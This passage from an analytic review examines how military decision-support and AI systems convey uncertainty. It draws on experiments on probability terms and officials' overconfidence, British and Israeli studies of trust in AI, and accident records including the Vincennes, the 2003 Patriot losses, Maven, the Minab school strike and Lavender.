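| Darkness | 0.77 | 63% | 56 points |
| Thickness | 0.72 | 54% | 53 points |

Sensitivity measures how much people's estimates rose as the intended probability rose. Words did better than thickness on sensitivity and on repeated links, but the other differences in the table could be due to chance. The sensitivity scores overstate how well the two visual formats worked, because the researchers gave full credit to people who read a chart backwards. On a real screen, an officer who took dark lines to mean "unlikely" would be badly misled, though a short key would probably prevent that.

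In all three formats, people disagreed widely about what the same link meant. One careless participant can widen the gap between the highest and lowest answers, but typical answers were also sometimes far from the official meanings. "Remote chance" means no more than about 5% on the British scale, but the median reading was 30%. "Highly unlikely", which should mean a higher probability than "remote chance", had a median of 10%. "Realistic possibility" covers 40% to just under 50%, but the median reading was 60%. If the threshold for boarding is 20%, an officer who read "remote chance" as 30% would board a ship that the analyst thought almost certainly innocent.

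These participants were Dutch speakers reading English terms, but Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which British and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance". They also report that printing the numerical ranges beside the words helps only moderately, partly because some readers ignore the ranges. Their experiment did not include plain percentages, which many intelligence agencies are reluctant to use, and participants did not have to make any decisions.

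### Overconfidence among officials

An officer who reads the software's figure correctly must still combine it with other knowledge, and officials' own probability judgements can be poor. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four defence colleges in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

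| Probability the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They generally gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so they did know something about the subjects. But 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

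Some officials chose from a list of terms instead of giving percentages. They were also overconfident, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials were more overconfident about future events than about current facts, although the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were asked about was true. Friedman tested this with 280 pairs of opposite questions. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two questions in a pair should add up to about 100%, but across all the pairs the sum averaged 110%. Friedman therefore advises officials to weigh several possibilities at once. A screen could encourage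 this by showing "no prohibited cargo: 19%" next to "prohibited cargo: 81%", though the study did not test displays.

A short warning about overconfidence made officials' answers more accurate. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a page explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of their results, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The page took about two minutes to read. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. But even the warned group did worse, on average, than if they had answered 50% every time. The study did not measure how long the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey.

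Analysts also have more time to research and discuss finished intelligence assessments than quick survey answers. Studies of real assessments have found both underconfidence and overconfidence. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them underconfident. Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. Friedman's results are therefore better evidence about first impressions than about finished assessments. First impressions matter most when a watch has little time.

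Such impressions can also enter the software's calculation, since the human source's likelihood ratio of 4 is one officer's judgement. That ratio would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. If the officer were as overconfident as the officials in the survey, whose 80% judgements were right 55% of the time, the ratio should be about 1.2. The fused estimate for the ship would then fall from 91% to 76%, below the 80% threshold. This officer may be better or worse calibrated than those officials, but the example shows why a fusion layer should record which of its inputs are personal judgements.

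Friedman recommends treating a "likely" outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and applying the same correction to other people's advice. This is sensible for a colleague's hunch, but it would be harmful for a well-calibrated estimate of 91%, because the corrected figure would fall below the threshold for boarding. To decide which estimates to lower, the watch needs to know whether anyone has checked the software's past estimates against outcomes.

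### Analysis with an AI tool under time pressure

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested an AI tool on a task close to an analyst's job. Their results cover 29 German soldiers aged 20 to 33, recruited from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies. All had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles, of which only about a third were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers had software that answered questions in full sentences with references, summarised articles, and marked names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

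Seven experienced military analysts did the same task with the keyword search and no time limit, and took almost four hours on average. The researchers scored the soldiers against the analysts' answers.

The soldiers with AI gave better answers overall. They did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, but not on questions that called for an argument. Both groups then rated the probability of several statements on NATO's five-point scale, and the ratings from the soldiers with AI were closer to the experts'. For example, the experts thought it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The soldiers with AI mostly agreed, while the others rated it "unlikely" on average.

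Both groups also rated their confidence in each judgement, given the quality of the information, as low, medium or high. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 29 soldiers and a three-point scale, the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in confidence. The tool seems to have improved the soldiers' work without making them more confident, whereas in several experiments with the public, AI support raised confidence but not accuracy. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that time pressure left both groups worried about what they had not read. The experts, who had time to read everything, were more confident than either group.

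The experiment has other limits as a guide to the watch's screen. It tested search and summaries, and the two groups differed in the whole set of AI functions, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. A judgment could also agree with the seven experts and still be wrong, particularly about an event that governments described in conflicting ways.

The AI search tool answered two trick questions wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The first question was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was "none". The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the articles contained none. If a tool can't report that it found nothing, analysts won't see the doubt that should send them back to the sources.

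### What senior readers ask for

Senior officials often read an assessment without seeing the evidence behind it. In Norway, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten such officials, mostly serving officers of general or admiral rank, and eight intelligence analysts. Most of the officials preferred words to numbers for expressing likelihood. They also complained that they could not tell how analysts arrived at a level of analytic confidence. Some thought analysts supplied plenty of facts but hesitated to make predictions.

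Everyone in the study wanted to know the value of information, meaning whether collecting more intelligence could change the decision. In the ship case, that value came from asking where the human source got the story. To decide whether to wait, these readers would need a statement such as "one phone call could change our advice" rather than "moderate confidence". If they had time, most senior readers also wanted to see several possible explanations or enemy plans, each with its likelihood and analytic confidence. Military planners usually present only the most likely plan and the most dangerous one.

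The study did not test whether meeting these preferences would improve decisions. The preference for words calls for caution because the Dutch experiment found wide disagreement about what the words mean.

A larger British study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), dealt specifically with AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government had to respond to a threat to an election, using reports based on the invented output of a machine-learning classifier.

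The officials examined the AI-based reports much more closely than they normally examine intelligence from other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They saw its output as a good reason to investigate, but not enough by itself for a high-stakes decision.

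Participants disagreed about how much detail they needed. A few asked how engineers had trained and tested the model and how well it had worked in the past. Others could not follow this information, and the people with technical knowledge dominated the discussion. One participant "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision" because they knew so little about AI. Participants needed an expert in the room to answer questions, and they also wanted briefings beforehand.

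The exercise does not establish that officials would be as careful in practice. They knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. There was also no comparison group that received the same reports without any mention of AI, so the closer scrutiny may have been partly a response to an unfamiliar scenario. Close scrutiny is useful only if it leads people to reject the wrong reports and accept the right ones, and the exercise could not test this because its case was invented and had no known outcome.

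The officials who wanted confirmation would probably have accepted a human report because it did not come from AI, but in the case of the ship, such a report may only repeat what the imagery showed. Officials should ask whether the second source is independent of the first, as well as whether a person supplied it.

### From many measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages before it reaches senior officials, a process they call "dimensionality reduction":

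1. Analysts receive detailed measures of the model, such as its error rates at different cut-offs, and information about where its training data came from.
2. They reduce these to two qualities, the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. They combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating.
4. The rating helps them choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement of analytic confidence.

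Some simplification is reasonable. Ministers and senior officials have little time, and the exercise showed that technical detail can exclude people from a decision they are supposed to make. Interviewees also warned that a long description of an AI tool could lead readers to give the tool too much weight. The analyst remains responsible for judging the model and allowing for its limits.

But the second step can remove information that changes the answer. Take three image models, each tested on a set of ships of which half carried prohibited cargo. If accuracy means the share of ships labelled correctly, all three are 85% accurate. Suppose they have also been equally consistent, so they earn the same rating. On the watch's route, where 5% of ships carry such cargo, their flags mean very different things:

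| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy in the test | Chance of cargo after a flag on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 2% | 85% | 65% |
| Second (the watch's model) | 80% | 10% | 85% | 30% |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 85% | 19% |

Analysts can tell these cases apart if they calculate the probability from the hit and false-alarm rates, but not if they rely on the rating. Hughes and colleagues expect analysts to have the detailed measures, so the damage depends on which figures analysts use to choose the probability term.

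The last step also risks confusing likelihood with analytic confidence, which official standards keep separate. Given a poor rating, one analyst might lower the likelihood from "highly likely" to "likely", while another might lower the analytic confidence instead. A third might do both, counting the same doubt twice. The proposal has no rule for choosing between these responses.

The rating would omit some kinds of doubt. It describes the model's general record, so it would not show that this particular ship is unlike any in the training data. Because it covers only one model at a time, it also could not show that several sources share an origin.

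Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which everyone gets a plain assessment and can ask for a technical annex. They also recommend short optional briefings before major decisions, training for analysts and officials, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They want PHIA to write guidance on how to word AI-related caveats and when to tell readers that AI was involved. But an official has to suspect a problem before asking for an annex about it. To preserve uncertainty, the plain assessment itself would have to include any doubt that could change the decision, such as whether the ship's human source is independent.

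### Stated trust and actual choices

Surveys of trust in military AI mostly record what officers think about systems described to them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to find out which ones affect people's answers. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, it was more precise, people kept some control over it and there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

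Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers set conditions for trusting AI, but an officer who sincerely favours human control in a survey can still approve a recommendation too quickly at the end of a long shift. Lushenko also notes that military culture and other people's behaviour can influence whether people adopt a technology, so trust in a system may partly reflect what a commander expects.

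*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real choices by using a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI for Military Support* that 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in its two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

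Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the study, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The result is consistent with the British exercise, where officials were also warier of AI than of other sources, and the West Point experiment, where cadets were harder to mislead than the public. These studies are evidence against the idea that military staff automatically accept whatever a machine recommends. In all of them, though, participants knew they were in a study, and none had worked with the system for months.

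The effect of extra detail is harder to interpret. According to the study's abstract, it encourages more thoughtful evaluation. But approving AI-based strikes as often as human-based ones is an improvement only if the additional approvals are for sound recommendations, and comparing approval rates for AI and human sources does not show whether they are.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar test in military ethics. Because earlier work had relied on surveys alone, the researchers placed participants in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about using lethal force. The findings suggest that people do not always consider an AI tool's information, although most researchers assume they do. If so, adding a probability to the watch's screen may have no effect on some officers, even if they say they understand it well.

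Trust in AI and reliance on it do not always change together, even within one experiment. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) cites work by Salimzadeh and colleagues in which people relied more on AI when tasks were complex and uncertain, but relied on it less appropriately. Their reported trust varied less with the type of task. A navy that surveyed its officers about trust could therefore miss a change in how they used the system.

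Dreslin and Baweja, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, propose a study of how professional analysts respond to uncertainty from large AI models. They plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they interpret and communicate uncertainty in their current work. The analysts would then say how they understand examples of AI output that express uncertainty in different ways, and which they prefer. When they published the plan in July 2025, an ethics board was still reviewing it and the interviews had not begun.

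Such interviews could reveal misunderstandings that a designer would not think to test, for example if analysts took a model's 80% to mean that four out of five sources agreed. The interviews could not show which format leads to better judgements, and the Dutch results suggest that a familiar format may not be a clear one. Dreslin and Baweja suggest a controlled experiment as a later step, which would give different participants different displays and measure trust, reliance and accuracy separately. They also suggest following analysts over time, which would help show whether those who heed warnings in their first week still do so after seeing hundreds.

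## Records of systems in use and of accidents

Accident investigations cover conditions that an experiment cannot reproduce, such as a crew in combat with a few minutes to decide whether to fire. The best-documented cases involve two American air-defence systems from the 1980s, Aegis on warships and Patriot on land. Neither relied on modern machine learning, but according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), both contained expert systems, an early form of AI, and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators allowed it. Much less is on the public record about newer systems.

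### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), analysts reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes, which contradicted much of what the crew had told Captain Rogers:

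| | Data in the ship's system | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Falling |
| Transponder | One code, of a type that all aircraft can send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Turned off the airway into an attack position |
| Type of aircraft | Unknown, because the system could not identify it | F-14 |

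The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but his transponder reader picked up signals only from a set distance, which he had to change by hand. He left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so the reader may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main system never attached the military code to the airliner, but another crew member soon tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. The tag did not show that it depended on one unconfirmed reading.

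The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Small read-outs at the operators' consoles did, and they showed the aircraft climbing. In the last minute, one operator repeatedly called out, eventually shouting, that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him, and later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the claim, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached it independently. Navy medical staff suggested that the operator was convinced he was tracking an F-14 and had unconsciously made the data fit that belief.

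*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, gives another explanation. The airliner's track number was first 4474. The computer then changed it to 4131, the number another ship was using, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships. But their timeline shows that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, between one and two minutes before the order to fire. At that time the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. If the later account is right, the captain had accurate data about the wrong aircraft, so a confidence score for the altitude would not have warned him.

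One officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals that might be expected from a fighter. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

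The crew had little time to resolve any of this. The flight lasted seven minutes, and the captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The decision came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of falling altitude.

Senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that any one item would have been decisive, because the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" that was approaching fast and not answering warnings. In effect, he believed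 the captain's threshold for firing was so low that the remaining doubt could not have changed the action. Crowe nevertheless wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis had no probability to display, so the useful improvement was to show the captain a reliable measurement.

### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a transponder query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

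The symbol conveyed more certainty than the data supported. The software's criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A missing transponder reply was already one of the criteria, so a battery crew that took it as separate confirmation would have counted it twice. The missing reply was also weak evidence, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked one of the two sets of codes that could have identified the aircraft.

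The Royal Air Force inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the crew's training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

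The second loss is the clearest official record of operators being reassured, though by agreement between sources rather than by a display of uncertainty. On 2 April a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting one hostile missile. The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot died. Two batteries of the same type can easily misread the same aircraft in the same way, so the second report should have been given much less weight than an independent one.

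Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made such mistakes more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged during the campaign and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot mistakenly engaged two of those flights, or about 1 in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 targets it engaged in this count. An operator who knew only how rarely the system mistook an aircraft for a missile could badly overestimate the chance that a given alarm was real.

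The board judged that the same automatic operation had succeeded in eight of the nine missile engagements and probably in the ninth, and no attacking missile caused any damage or deaths. It said that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, but that such a system was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

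### The Maven Smart System

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, find possible targets and plan strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how 20 people in an Army corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

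In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. These figures describe capacity and do not show how many targets people checked. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have just under three minutes per target.

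In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson compares the screen to Google Earth, with white dots on a map. Each dot shows details such as coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. She also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came to trust the system. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, and could see little of why the software had flagged them.

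Public descriptions of Maven do not establish whether its operators see confidence values. The targeter might have seen a percentage without reasons, or just a label, so his account is not evidence for or against showing uncertainty. It also omits how many of the targets he accepted were wrong and what checks followed his click. If nearly all the targets were right, it was reasonable to accept nearly all of them, but it is worrying that he could not have identified the wrong ones from what was on his screen.

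### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon began an investigation in March. By September it had not published the findings, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

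Several news outlets repeat those officials' claims, but they mostly relay a single Bloomberg investigation, so they add little independent confirmation. Bloomberg's sources describe three kinds of failure.

The data were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays that commercial satellite pictures showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system. The New York Times had reported that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. It is still unexplained why images of roughly that age would not show features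 visible in 2018.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command also relied on Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although the software was not checking for such flaws.

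Human review was brief, and more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* passes on the claim that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had reduced the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

The published accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed an existing entry, whether it displayed a score or the age of the images, or what the people who approved the strike saw. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a United Nations fact-finding mission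 found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed the work of the UN council that received the mission's report.

On the evidence so far, a confidence score might not have helped. A score calculated from the main database could have shown very high confidence that the site was military, because the contrary evidence was in another system. The analyst's note, or the date when someone last confirmed the site's use, would have been a better warning. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many real errors they catch or how many false warnings they give.

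### A Chinese ship

One reported incident closely resembles the watch's problem. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both signals intelligence and open-source data, and the article uses the case to warn about combining information from very different sources.

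It describes the incident in one sentence, without naming the ship or the system or giving a date. The reader cannot tell how confident the analysts were, whether the sources shared an origin, or what stopped the boarding. The case would support showing doubt if an officer asked for one more check and it exposed a mistake, but it would reveal nothing about the value of human review if the ship sailed out of reach. The incident is a good reason to ask the military for more detail, but it is weak evidence about displays.

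### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is unusual because press reports describe its score. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The outlets reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, a number that depended on where the army set the cut-off. A check of a sample had found about 10% of the identifications wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

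The Israeli military disputed this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco nevertheless list Lavender among military systems that use AI to support decisions, usually about targets.

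Outsiders cannot inspect the system to settle the dispute. It is unclear whether the officers who approved strikes saw the rating or only the resulting label. Even if they saw the rating, a 20-second check of a person's sex would not have tested whether it was right. If the officers' account is accurate, people knew the system's overall error rate but had no practical way to find the individual errors.

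### What buyers ask for

Some military buyers now ask for confidence scores. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was inviting bids for software to track missile and space threats. Military Times quotes its request for "actionable, confidence-scored alerts", based on sources such as live video, radar, satellite images and classified reports. The software must deliver results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

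Contractors should also show that their tools are much faster and more accurate than existing ones. The requirements quoted in Military Times do not mention calibration. A product could therefore attach "90%" to alerts that are right 60% of the time and still meet the request for a score. To rule this out, the buyer could ask for results on cases that the contractor had never seen, including unfamiliar objects and duplicate reports.

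The five-second limit covers the software's processing but not the time a person needs to understand the alert. The buyer wants the product to support automated workflows as well as human analysts, so software may act on some alerts before a person sees them. In those workflows, another program would compare the score with a threshold, and any calibration error would directly affect the action.

That same month, witnesses at a hearing in Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports fears that targeting will outpace people's ability to verify it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the Iran campaign, had written in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could cut some processes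 from hours or days to seconds. Under that arrangement, a person can make every final decision and still have no time to check the evidence for it.

### Secrecy, hindsight and missing comparisons

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about any of these systems. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of military AI depend partly on educated guesswork. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and even the board often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The Vincennes investigators had excellent radar recordings but could not recover what the captain and his adviser had done at their consoles, so nobody can be sure which information the two men looked at before the captain fired.

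Investigators also mostly study disasters. They don't open an inquiry when an officer sees a low score, asks for another look and lets an airliner pass, or when an officer ignores a doubtful score and happens to be right. Without those cases, readers cannot tell from the records how often a display helps. The records can also make trusting software look more dangerous than it is, since the same trust may have helped the Patriot crews stop all the missiles they engaged.

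Hindsight makes the important clue look more obvious than it was. The Vincennes captain had more than a dozen reasons to suspect an attack, but a reader who knows that the aircraft was an airliner tends to notice the few signs that it was not attacking. Memory can also change to fit events. One crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Dreslin and Baweja call the case a "just-so" story, a plausible account that nobody can test.

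None of these cases has a comparison group. The closest is the USS Sides, whose captain tracked the same airliner and judged it harmless. But the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats, so these differences, rather than a better display, could explain his better judgement.
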